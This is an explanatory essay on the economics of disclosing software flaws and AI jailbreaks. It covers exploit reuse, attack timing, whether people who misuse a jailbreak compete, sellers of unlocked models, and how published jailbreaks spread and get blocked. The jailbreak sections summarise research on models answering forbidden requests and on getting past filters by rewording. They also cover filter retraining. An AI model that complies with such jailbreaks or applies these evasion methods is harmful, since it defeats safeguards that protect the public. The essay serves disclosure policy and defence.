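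Attackers might also have limited time. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that building a new exploit takes enough effort that attackers who target ordinary users in large numbers prefer to keep using an old one while it still works. They studied Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. When a computer was attacked twice through the same software, the second attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one unless more than two years had passed. Attackers took three or four years to replace their exploits completely.

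Allodi and colleagues cite the unchanged attack volume to support their view that attackers are slow to take up new flaws. But attackers' limited effort doesn't explain that result by itself. If publication drew busy attackers to a flaw, they would attack it more and other flaws less. Mitra and Ransbotham counted attacks on the disclosed flaws themselves, so something must also have made attackers abandon those flaws early.

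*Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), a summary for LSE Business Review, argues that attackers abandon a flaw when their attacks stop working, so the earlier end of the attacks suggests that full disclosure also sped up defenders' countermeasures.

Publication could make attacks happen earlier without changing the total, if it speeds up patching by the same factor. At the rates used earlier, 2% a day for attacks and 8% for patches, attackers eventually get 20% of the exposed machines. If publication doubles both rates, they still get 20%, but the average machine stays exposed for five days instead of ten. If the attack rate doubles but the patching rate rises only to 14%, attackers get 22%.

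Some separate evidence suggests that disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* draws this conclusion from data on vendors. According to notes on the blog rud.is from a 2011 talk about Mitra and Ransbotham's research, vendors were also quicker to patch flaws that were disclosed immediately.

Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many other flaws. They suggest that attackers may choose these periods because security staff are busy. This fits the idea that defenders' responses limit attacks. If attackers' time were the main limit, we might expect a smaller effect when they had more flaws to choose from.

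Faster countermeasures are therefore a better explanation than the idea that earlier attackers had taken everything, though the alerts can't rule out either. If Mitra and Ransbotham are right, most attackers left because defenders had closed the opportunity.

### Attacks before and after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied what happened when a secret flaw became public and when it got a patch. They used 14 *honeypots*, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which makes attacks easier to recognize. The honeypots recorded traffic during nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for attacks on them.

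The study compared flaws that were newly published or patched with flaws whose status didn't change, to allow for general changes in attack activity. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks a day per honeypot. Patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48, while revealing and patching a secret flaw at the same time added 0.25. Overall, attacks spiked after publication and then declined.

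Attackers also seemed to learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but 16 days after one became public with a patch.

These estimates rest on little data, since only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Patched flaws attracted more attacks than published flaws without a patch in one regression, but fewer in another that accounted for the time since publication and patching. Honeypots mostly record automated attacks, because someone targeting a particular company has no reason to attack one.

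Arora, Nandkumar and Telang thought it plausible that an attacker gains less from a system that someone else already controls, but they left this competition out of their economic model. They expected attacks to decline after publication both because owners protect their systems and because attackers interfere with each other. The decline they observed doesn't show which mattered more.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, report much larger increases. They had records of program files downloaded on 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. When Symantec later identified a file as malicious, they could search the records to see when it had first appeared, and so find attacks that nobody had noticed at the time.

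"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously recognized as zero-days. The secret attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, averaging 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold.

Bilge and Dumitras measured this increase by counting distinct malicious files, and found between 183 and 85,000 more of them each day after disclosure. One criminal can repackage the same exploit into thousands of different files, so the number of attackers or victims may have grown much less. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain such a large increase, and thought it more likely that other criminals were reusing exploits already known to work.

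Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The first attackers had evidently left most potential victims alone, either because they couldn't reach them or because they wanted only particular targets. Later attackers could therefore find plenty of new victims without competing with the first ones. In the pool model, publication would then have increased the total taken rather than divided a fixed amount.

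But better detection may explain part of the increase. Security companies look harder for attacks on a flaw once they know about it, and even a search of old records misses files that nobody identifies as malicious. The method missed an average of eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts had found.

Growing attacks can also lead to disclosure. An exploit that spreads to more computers is more likely to be noticed, and someone may then report the flaw just as attacks are increasing rapidly. Bilge and Dumitras didn't have a comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so they couldn't show how much attacks would have increased without disclosure.

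### Does public exploit code predict attacks?

Publishing a working exploit helps attackers more than announcing that a flaw exists. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* examines almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Of these, 6.5% had exploit code available, 3.7% had evidence of attacks, and only 1.3% had both.

These figures imply that attackers used 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the others, so they were about eight times as likely to use a flaw if it had public code. Public code was still an unreliable predictor of attacks, because four out of five flaws with code had no recorded attacks, and about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public code.

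Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much recorded activity as those without it, and six times as many organizations detected that activity. But researchers and attackers both have reason to prefer flaws that are easy to exploit in popular programs, so attackers might have used these flaws heavily even without the published code. When Kenna Security repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run code on a remote machine, the difference grew to nearly 30-fold. Those flaws are more alike in one respect, but they may still differ in how popular the software was and how easy they were to exploit.

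The report also found that when exploit code came out before the patch, attacks occurred an average of 98 days earlier, measured from the date of the patch. The Cyentia Institute, which analyzed the data for Kenna Security, checked whether early code helped defenders by prompting them to fix flaws sooner, and found no evidence that it did. Fixing a flaw took an average of 63 days when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did.

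This seems to contradict Mitra and Ransbotham's explanation that full disclosure speeds up countermeasures, but the two studies are more than a decade apart and compare different things. A researcher can publish a flaw immediately without releasing an exploit, and exploit code can appear before a patch even when the finder didn't choose full disclosure.

The 98-day figure is also hard to interpret because it is measured from the patch. Suppose attackers start using two flaws 60 days after each becomes public. If one flaw is patched on day 10 and the other on day 50, the attacks come 50 days after the first patch but only 10 days after the second. The second flaw seems to be attacked 40 days earlier, although attackers waited equally long. Exploit code is more likely to come out before the patch when the patch is late, so this could explain some of the difference.

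Published code may also make attacks easier to detect, because defenders can use it to write a *signature*, a pattern that security software uses to recognize an attack. The same attacks might then appear in the data sooner without having started sooner. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* raised this objection to an earlier volume of the research.

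Cyentia tested the objection in the later volume. For 17% of flaws, a signature detected an attack on its first day in use, which suggests that some attacks had already been going on unseen. But less than 0.2% of all recorded activity occurred on that first day. According to SC Magazine, signatures arrived a median of 27 days after the patch when exploit code came before the patch, compared with 4 days when the patch came first. Faster detection therefore doesn't seem to explain the earlier attacks.

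More recent data also show that signatures can lag well behind public code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a tool that turns proofs of concept into rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Of the 45 flaws tested, 37 had a published detection rule. For 33 of these, a proof of concept had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. During that time, attackers could use the code while many defenders had no shared rule to detect it. The tool also shows that publishing code can help defenders if they turn it into rules quickly.

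Timing may matter less for flaws that attackers would have used anyway. The same paper looks at serious flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. For those with public exploit code, the code appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. Attackers who were already using a flaw by then didn't need the code, but it could have helped others use the flaw too.

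Cyentia went too far in concluding that it had ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, because it didn't test whether attackers and the people who write public exploits simply favor the same flaws. Kenna Security, which commissioned the analysis, also sells help deciding which flaws to fix. The results make it hard to argue that early exploit code generally helps defenders patch faster, but they don't show how many attacks the code caused.

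### More published flaws, but no more exploited ones

Researchers can also study how attackers respond when the number of disclosures changes sharply. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which couldn't get access.

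Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month had been 1.4% and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. For example, if a firm's disclosures rose from 1,000 to 2,500 while the share fell from 1.4% to 0.5%, attackers would exploit 14 flaws before the change and 12 or 13 after it.

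So attackers didn't respond to the extra disclosures by exploiting more flaws, at least at first. We would expect this if they had limited time, or already had the few good exploits they needed. But most of the decline in the share came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure. The chance that a disclosed flaw was one of these fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. Mosk interprets this to mean that the AI helped firms find flaws that attackers had not yet discovered.

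The result is little evidence about full disclosure, because most of the additional flaws came from vendors searching software they could fix themselves, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. A researcher who publishes an exploit without warning gives the vendor no time to fix the flaw first. Mosk also looked for exploitation only within one month in the main comparison, and within three months in a comparison with large non-Chinese firms. Attackers who take years to replace their exploits, like those in Allodi and colleagues' data, may still exploit some of these flaws later.

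### What does a time to exploit of minus seven days mean?

*Time to exploit* is the delay before attackers first use a flaw. DeepStrike's *Zero Day Exploit Statistics 2025* reports that Mandiant estimated the average at 32 days across 2021 and 2022, 5 days for flaws disclosed in 2023, and −7 days in its 2026 report, where the negative number means that attacks came first on average.

A negative time to exploit can mean that attacks began before public disclosure or before a patch. DeepStrike, a security company, defines time to exploit as the interval between public disclosure and active use, but explains the −7 days as exploitation before a patch. If a researcher publishes a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the vendor releases a patch on Friday, the attack comes two days after disclosure but two days before the patch. Attackers who act before a patch is released can't have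 learned of the flaw from that patch, but they might have learned of it from an earlier publication. If they act before anything is published, they must have found the flaw themselves or obtained it privately.

The average time from patch to attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers use nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth 97 days before its patch, the average is −7 days. The average can also be positive when most attacks come before the patch, as with Mandiant's 2023 figure, where attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws as zero-days.

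Counting cases is therefore more informative. Of the flaws that attackers first exploited in 2025, 28.96% were attacked on or before the day their CVE record appeared, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck that DeepStrike cites. The first attackers could not have learned of most of these flaws from publication. The exceptions are flaws attacked later on the day the record appeared and flaws already published elsewhere. The first attackers of the other 71% could have relied on publication, but we can't tell whether they did.

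All these figures leave out flaws that attackers never use, because such flaws have no time-to-exploit to measure, so they can't show how often publication leads to an attack. The average can also fall because defenders improve. If attackers use five flaws immediately and five others after 100 days, the average is 50 days. If patches then prevent all the late attacks, the average drops to zero, although attackers now use half as many flaws.

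Recorded exploitation dates are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined public records for 3,758 exploited flaws. About two-thirds of the exploitation dates were the day a catalog listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. CISA listed 287 flaws on November 3, 2021, the day its catalog opened. By that date, a flaw published in January 2020 would seem to have taken 22 months to exploit, even if attackers had used it within hours.

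Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found an error in their own data that is even more of a problem for studies of publication. One of their sources had recorded the release of exploit code as an attack, and this accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. Anyone using those dates would therefore conclude that attacks begin as soon as exploit code appears.

In the corrected data, evidence of exploitation came after disclosure for 2,389 flaws, a median of 298 days later, and before disclosure for only 69. That median is very different from Mandiant's average of −7 days. The data cover flaws from many years and rely heavily on catalog dates, so they probably make attackers look slower than they are.

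Data on recent flaws can make attackers look faster than they are. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a median time to exploit of about 550 days for flaws published from 2019 to 2021, and 3 to 11 days, depending on severity, for those published from 2024 to 2026. The data end on July 1, 2026, so a flaw published on June 1 is included only if attackers exploited it within a month, while one from 2019 could be exploited years later and still be included. This cutoff would shorten the recent median even if attackers hadn't changed their behavior, though it may not explain such a large drop.

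Time to exploit, even when accurate, measures only when the first attack happened. It was −58 days for the Microsoft Exchange flaws of 2021, and the additional groups that joined in after the patches came out did not change that figure.

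## Do people who misuse a jailbreak compete with one another?

People who misuse the same jailbreak mostly don't compete, because the model produces something new for each of them, whereas a system breached with a software exploit may hold only a limited amount to steal. They compete mainly if they use what the model produces to pursue the same victims or customers. But nearly all of them need the jailbreak to keep working, so the time before the developer blocks it is often the only thing they have to share.

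### What do users get out of a jailbreak?

Some people only want to see what a model will do. The survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that many people jailbreak chatbots to explore their limits, to amuse themselves or to get information the chatbot refuses to provide. One person's amusement doesn't reduce another's. Hobbyists may compete for credit by trying to be the first to break a new model, as in Kathy's example of the doctoral thesis.

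People who use a jailbreak to get dangerous knowledge don't compete for it. If two people ask how to make the same poison, each can get a complete answer. People who make abusive images don't compete either. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes Storm-2139, a network whose customers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. One customer's images didn't stop another from making more of the same person and harming them further.

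Fraudsters do compete with one another. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied almost 98,000 threads from cybercrime forums, from November 2022 to December 2025. They found that AI had mainly affected activities that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, some romance scams, and fraud that pushes websites up in search results. Each of these depends on something limited: people's attention, lonely people with savings, or places at the top of a results page. Hughes and colleagues think that this saturation, together with the models' safeguards, has helped keep new AI-related harms from growing. But their evidence is forum posts, so it can't show whether average takings fell.

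AI can also make scammers compete sooner by letting each one handle more victims. Suppose 10,000 people would fall for a romance scam this year and each scammer has time for ten of them, so reaching them all takes 1,000 scammers. If a chatbot lets each scammer handle 200 people, 50 scammers are enough. A 51st has to take victims from the others, but by then the scammers have reached all 10,000. Much of this may not require a jailbreak, since an affectionate message looks harmless on its own, and forum users mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than ones built for crime.

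| What the user wants | Does another user leave less? | What limits the total |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement or curiosity | No | Time before the jailbreak stops working |
| Dangerous knowledge | No | Time before the jailbreak stops working |
| Abusive images | No | Time before the jailbreak stops working |
| Fraud and spam | Yes, once fraudsters crowd each other | Victims and attention |
| Income from selling unlocked access | Yes | Paying customers |
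| Mass harm | No | How many people want to cause it and are able to |

People who use a jailbreak to break into computers compete with other attackers as much as any exploit user does. How much they compete depends on whether they want money, documents or disruption.

### When one more user matters more than a thousand

People who want to kill many others have no pool of profits to divide. In the pool model, attackers stop joining when there are too many of them to make money, but this would not discourage a terrorist group.

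Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Boko Haram reportedly trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. Some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, according to the paper. Reports like these show that such groups are interested in jailbreaks, but not how much the models' answers have helped them.

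The expected harm from a jailbreak is each person's chance of using it to cause a disaster, multiplied by the size of the disaster and added up over everyone who learns the jailbreak. In a hypothetical case, an attack would kill 10,000 people. A thousand curious hobbyists each have a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying it out with the jailbreak's help, so together they add 0.01 expected deaths. A single group already planning an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance and adds 10 expected deaths, a thousand times as many as all the hobbyists together.

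A thousand harmless users are therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak is safe to publish. Publication is most dangerous if it reaches someone who wanted to do harm and couldn't have found the jailbreak alone.

### How many people share the time before a block?

As with a secret software flaw, people who share a jailbreak divide the uses available before the developer discovers it, but not those between discovery and a block. Suppose the developer notices 1% of uses and each person uses the jailbreak five times a day. The developer would discover it after about 100 uses on average, which would take one person 20 days but ten people only two days, at 10 uses each. After discovery, each person could still use it five times a day until the block, however many others were using it.

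| Setting | Total uses by 10 people | Total uses by 1,000 people | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, blocked an hour after discovery | 102 | 308 | Falls from 10 to 0.3 |
| Hosted model, blocked a week after discovery | 450 | 35,100 | Falls from 45 to 35 |
| Open-weight model, never blocked (first year) | 18,250 | 1,825,000 | Stays at 1,825 |

People who use the same jailbreak compete strongly for the limited time it works only if the developer blocks it quickly. Even then, blocking it doesn't stop anyone who already has what they wanted, such as someone who needed only twenty answers and got them on the first day.

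The developer of a hosted model can at least fix it centrally. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released. The method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, which made the jailbreak useless during the suspension. A router manufacturer can't suspend the routers in people's homes. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

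An imperfect block can still shorten a jailbreak's useful life. If one attempt in 100 gets through, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the 99 or so failures give the developer many chances to notice and close the account. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting how success rises with the number of attempts, because readers can't tell from a single success rate whether a model is robust or just has a low risk on each attempt.

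A developer can sometimes block one version of a jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce, and to shut down successful ones quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers jailbreaks a problem that takes long-term work to fix, but they disagree because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

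Who is right affects what users have to share. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how well four leading models withstood publicly known kinds of jailbreak. They mostly adapted published ideas because they expected exact copies to work less well, since developers block versions that circulate widely. Suppose a user needs a day to write a new version after each block. If the developer blocks each version after three days, the user has a working jailbreak 75% of the time, compared with 20% if the developer needs only six hours.

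People who copy the same jailbreak prompt all lose it when one of them gets caught. If they know the idea behind it and each write their own version, one person getting caught need not affect the rest, unless the developer can use that person's version to block the others. Publishing the idea can therefore do more lasting damage than publishing a prompt that works today.

People who misuse a jailbreak on an open-weight model may not have to share a limited period before it is fixed, because the developer can neither watch nor fix downloaded copies. Users may not need a jailbreak either, because they can alter the model themselves or download a version someone else has altered. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found more than 11,000 such "uncensored" models, which can produce material such as hate speech and malicious code.

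Known jailbreaks may add less to the danger of open-weight models than their permanence suggests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these models and found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly, possibly because they recognized the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests.

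The percentages are rough because an automated judge scored the answers. In a comparison with human ratings, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would have reported at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe. The answers in the comparison may have been harder to judge.

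An old open-weight model also matters less as better tools become available. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks rates them by how much they add to the tools attackers already have. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. One that does so today gets the lowest rating, because every scanner can detect it.

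The same reasoning applies to hosted models. In the Amazon case, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, since the government was restricting its product at the time. But if the finding is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

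### One request or many, one model or many

A jailbreak's *breadth* is the range of requests it works on, and its *transfer* is the range of models it works on. A narrow jailbreak is useful only to people with one particular question, whereas a universal one could serve a terrorist, a fraudster and a bored teenager. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

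Breadth matters most to someone who needs many different answers. Suppose a project requires ten, and a jailbreak works on 75% of requests. If the failures are independent, it works for all ten only 5.6% of the time. If it works on 95% of requests, that chance rises to 60%. A modest gain in breadth can make a jailbreak useful for a whole project rather than only parts of it.

Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of the universal jailbreaks they found by random search worked in only one field, while those that experts put together more often worked in three or more. In July 2026 the experts tried 500 jailbreaks on each model and found 385 universal ones for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave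 report that by early August somebody had found one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model that passes such a test isn't necessarily secure.

Transfer adds less to what a user can learn, since getting the same answer again from another model helps little. It mainly lets users pick the most capable model and switch when a developer blocks the jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works on four hosted models, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of blocking it on any given day. Any one model stays open for an average of ten days, but the last of the four stays open for an average of about 20. If the first developer to notice immediately warned the others and they all blocked it, users would have only about three days. If one of the four is an open-weight model, the jailbreak never stops working on downloaded copies.

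0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates submissions to a bug bounty program from 0 to 10. It weights the share of vendors and models affected at 40%, flexibility across subjects at 30% and how dangerous the outputs are at 30%. Because the formula adds these scores, a jailbreak that worked on every model and subject but produced nothing dangerous could score 7, although 0DIN also has a threshold for eligibility. Anthropic avoids this by giving the lowest rating to any jailbreak with no capability gain, however broad it is.

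### Are the answers any good?

A model can comply with a forbidden request and still give a bad answer. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted answers from Claude Fable 5 on subjects such as explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, and that a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

Researchers can't easily check whether weapon instructions work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless math and biology questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with their accuracy before the restrictions. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of accuracy lost on questions the model agreed to answer, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. The tax was almost zero for some methods and as high as 92% for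 others, even when they were about equally good at getting past refusals.

Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length, and about 2% under the most effective jailbreak.

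Jailbreaks did more damage to reasoning than to recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on the questions that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on those that needed the most. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on a task, the loss was 40%. Even a small loss can matter over many steps. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row and accuracy is normally 90%, the chance of getting them all is 35%. A 7.7% loss lowers accuracy to 83% and that chance to 16%, though someone who can recognize a wrong answer can ask again.

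Zhu and colleagues kept the best result from ten ways of asking each set of questions, so their figures reflect what a skilled user could get. Most of the jailbreaks also couldn't get past the classifiers Anthropic was using by then. The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and answering them is very different from building a weapon. Still, developers can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will be too impaired to help. A better answer for one user also doesn't make the next user's answer worse.

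### Don't sellers of unlocked access compete?

Criminals charge for access to unlocked models, which could make people who know a jailbreak rivals. Storm-2139 was organized as a business. Some members created the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and customers used them to make images. Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 services that sold jailbroken AI. Each new seller in such a market can take customers from the others, and publishing the jailbreak could put them all out of business.

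But competition that lowers sellers' income can also increase misuse. Suppose 1,000 people would pay for unlocked access, with their maximum prices spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month. A single seller with negligible costs earns the most by charging $50, which brings in 500 customers and $25,000. If competition pushes the price down to $10, 900 people buy access and the sellers earn only $9,000 between them. Their income falls by almost two-thirds, while the number of people misusing the model rises by 80%. Publication could make access free for anyone able to follow the instructions. Lin and colleagues found forum users already sharing techniques and scripts for building cheap alternatives to paid criminal models.

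Stolen accounts are a better reason to expect competition among users. Storm-2139 accessed AI services with other customers' login details, and an account may have a spending limit or be closed once its owner notices the charges. If users could only get access through stolen accounts, publishing a jailbreak would mostly add to the number of people competing for them. But many users can open their own account or download an open-weight model.

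The sellers also have to share a jailbreak's lifetime. The 212 services ran on only eight underlying ones, or about 26 for each, so a single block could put many sellers out of business at once. People who sell tools for hiding malware from antivirus software have a similar problem. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) describes sellers who guarantee that the malware will stay undetected for a certain period and offer refunds or replacements if it doesn't. One customer's careless attack can shorten that period for another.

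## How do published jailbreaks spread, and how long do they work?

In 2023, people copied jailbreaks freely from one website to another, and many kept working for months. Forum users now report that a new one usually lasts a week or less, although that is their impression rather than a measurement. Slightly altered versions can keep working after a developer blocks the original.

### How jailbreaks moved around in 2023

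In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts (the texts people give to AI models) that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had labeled 1,405 of the prompts, or 9%, as jailbreaks.

Most of the people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 of them over 250 days.

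Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, these small groups appeared in two places, and two accounts posted them over 42 days. For the larger groups, the averages were seven places, 24 accounts and 208 days.

In tests by Shen and colleagues, obscure jailbreaks were nearly as effective as popular ones. The researchers asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, questions that OpenAI's rules barred it from answering. It answered 68.5% of them with jailbreaks from the larger groups and 64.4% with jailbreaks from the small ones. This gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that people copied the jailbreaks that worked and dropped the rest. Where somebody happened to post a jailbreak may have mattered more than how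 well it worked.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. But from September 2023, those websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so visitors could use the jailbreak without copying its text.

One group of jailbreaks that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The people who shared them had asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. They were treating the jailbreaks as a club good, until somebody broke the informal embargo.

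### Online for 240 days, but working for how long?

Five of the jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That figure measures how long people could find the jailbreak rather than how long it worked, since a jailbreak can stay online after OpenAI blocks it.

Shen and colleagues provide better evidence by testing jailbreaks from the larger groups on three versions of GPT-3.5.

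| Version | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with an average jailbreak | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered about 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, partly because the list included requests for legal and financial advice. The jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one. Most had stopped working by the November version, but we can't tell from three tests when in those five months OpenAI blocked them.

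By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question combined with an average jailbreak than one asked directly. It still refused when the researchers combined blocked jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as what one plus one is. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognized the jailbreaks regardless of the question.

A safeguard like this is vulnerable to rewording. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the jailbreaks, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Across several ways of rewriting them, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, still well below the original 68.5%. They typically needed fewer than ten rewrites to find one that worked better than the blocked version, but this was easy because the blocked versions had such a low average success rate.

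The November update also missed some jailbreaks from the small groups. Three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. A developer who blocks only the most widely shared jailbreaks can miss equally effective ones that few people have copied.

### From months to days

More recent evidence comes mainly from people complaining that their jailbreaks have stopped working. Hughes and colleagues later extended their study of cybercrime forums to July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. They found widespread frustration from late 2024 onward. Working jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually lasted only "a week or a few days." Forum users were still very interested in jailbreaks in 2026, but the methods were becoming more elaborate.

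These complaints probably make jailbreaks in general look shorter-lived than they are, because people have a reason to ask for a new jailbreak when theirs stops working and to keep quiet while it still works. If nine public jailbreaks last five days each and a private one lasts a year, forum readers will hear mostly about the nine. The complaints are more informative about published jailbreaks, but users could still mistake a chance refusal for a permanent block.

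*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) uses records of real conversations with AI models instead of forum posts. The models' answers became less toxic over time, which the paper attributes to model updates. Users' attempts stayed about equally complex, so the improvement evidently didn't come from a switch to simpler attempts that were easier to stop. But toxicity is an imperfect measure of harm, since a politely worded answer can still help someone commit a crime. The attempts may also have changed since then, given the elaborate methods Hughes and colleagues saw in 2026.

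As jailbreaks for hosted models became less reliable, forum users turned to sharing well-established ones for open-weight models, where they keep working. But open-weight models take a powerful computer to run, and users found them slower and much less useful than the leading hosted models.

### Retraining the filter

Developers can train the model itself to resist a new jailbreak, or train a separate filter to recognize it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can update a filter much more often.

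Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023, to find out how often a filter needs updating. They trained a filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the filter every week, using its own labels for which requests were jailbreaks instead of human labels. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with the original and retrained filters both set to block 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake. At that rate, a service that receives 100 million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them.

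The unchanged filter still caught more than nine in ten jailbreaks after nine months, so most new jailbreaks must have resembled old ones. But if one new jailbreak in 20 gets past the filter, users can abandon the other 19 and copy the one that works, and the filter could then miss most jailbreak attempts.

Weekly retraining can also reinforce the filter's mistakes, because if it labels a completely new kind of jailbreak as harmless, it is then trained on that label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that checks whether a suspicious text also gets a model to answer other questions known to be harmful. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained filter, but caught some new kinds that the filter didn't recognize. The study assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the filter, so it didn't test either system against people deliberately trying to get around it.

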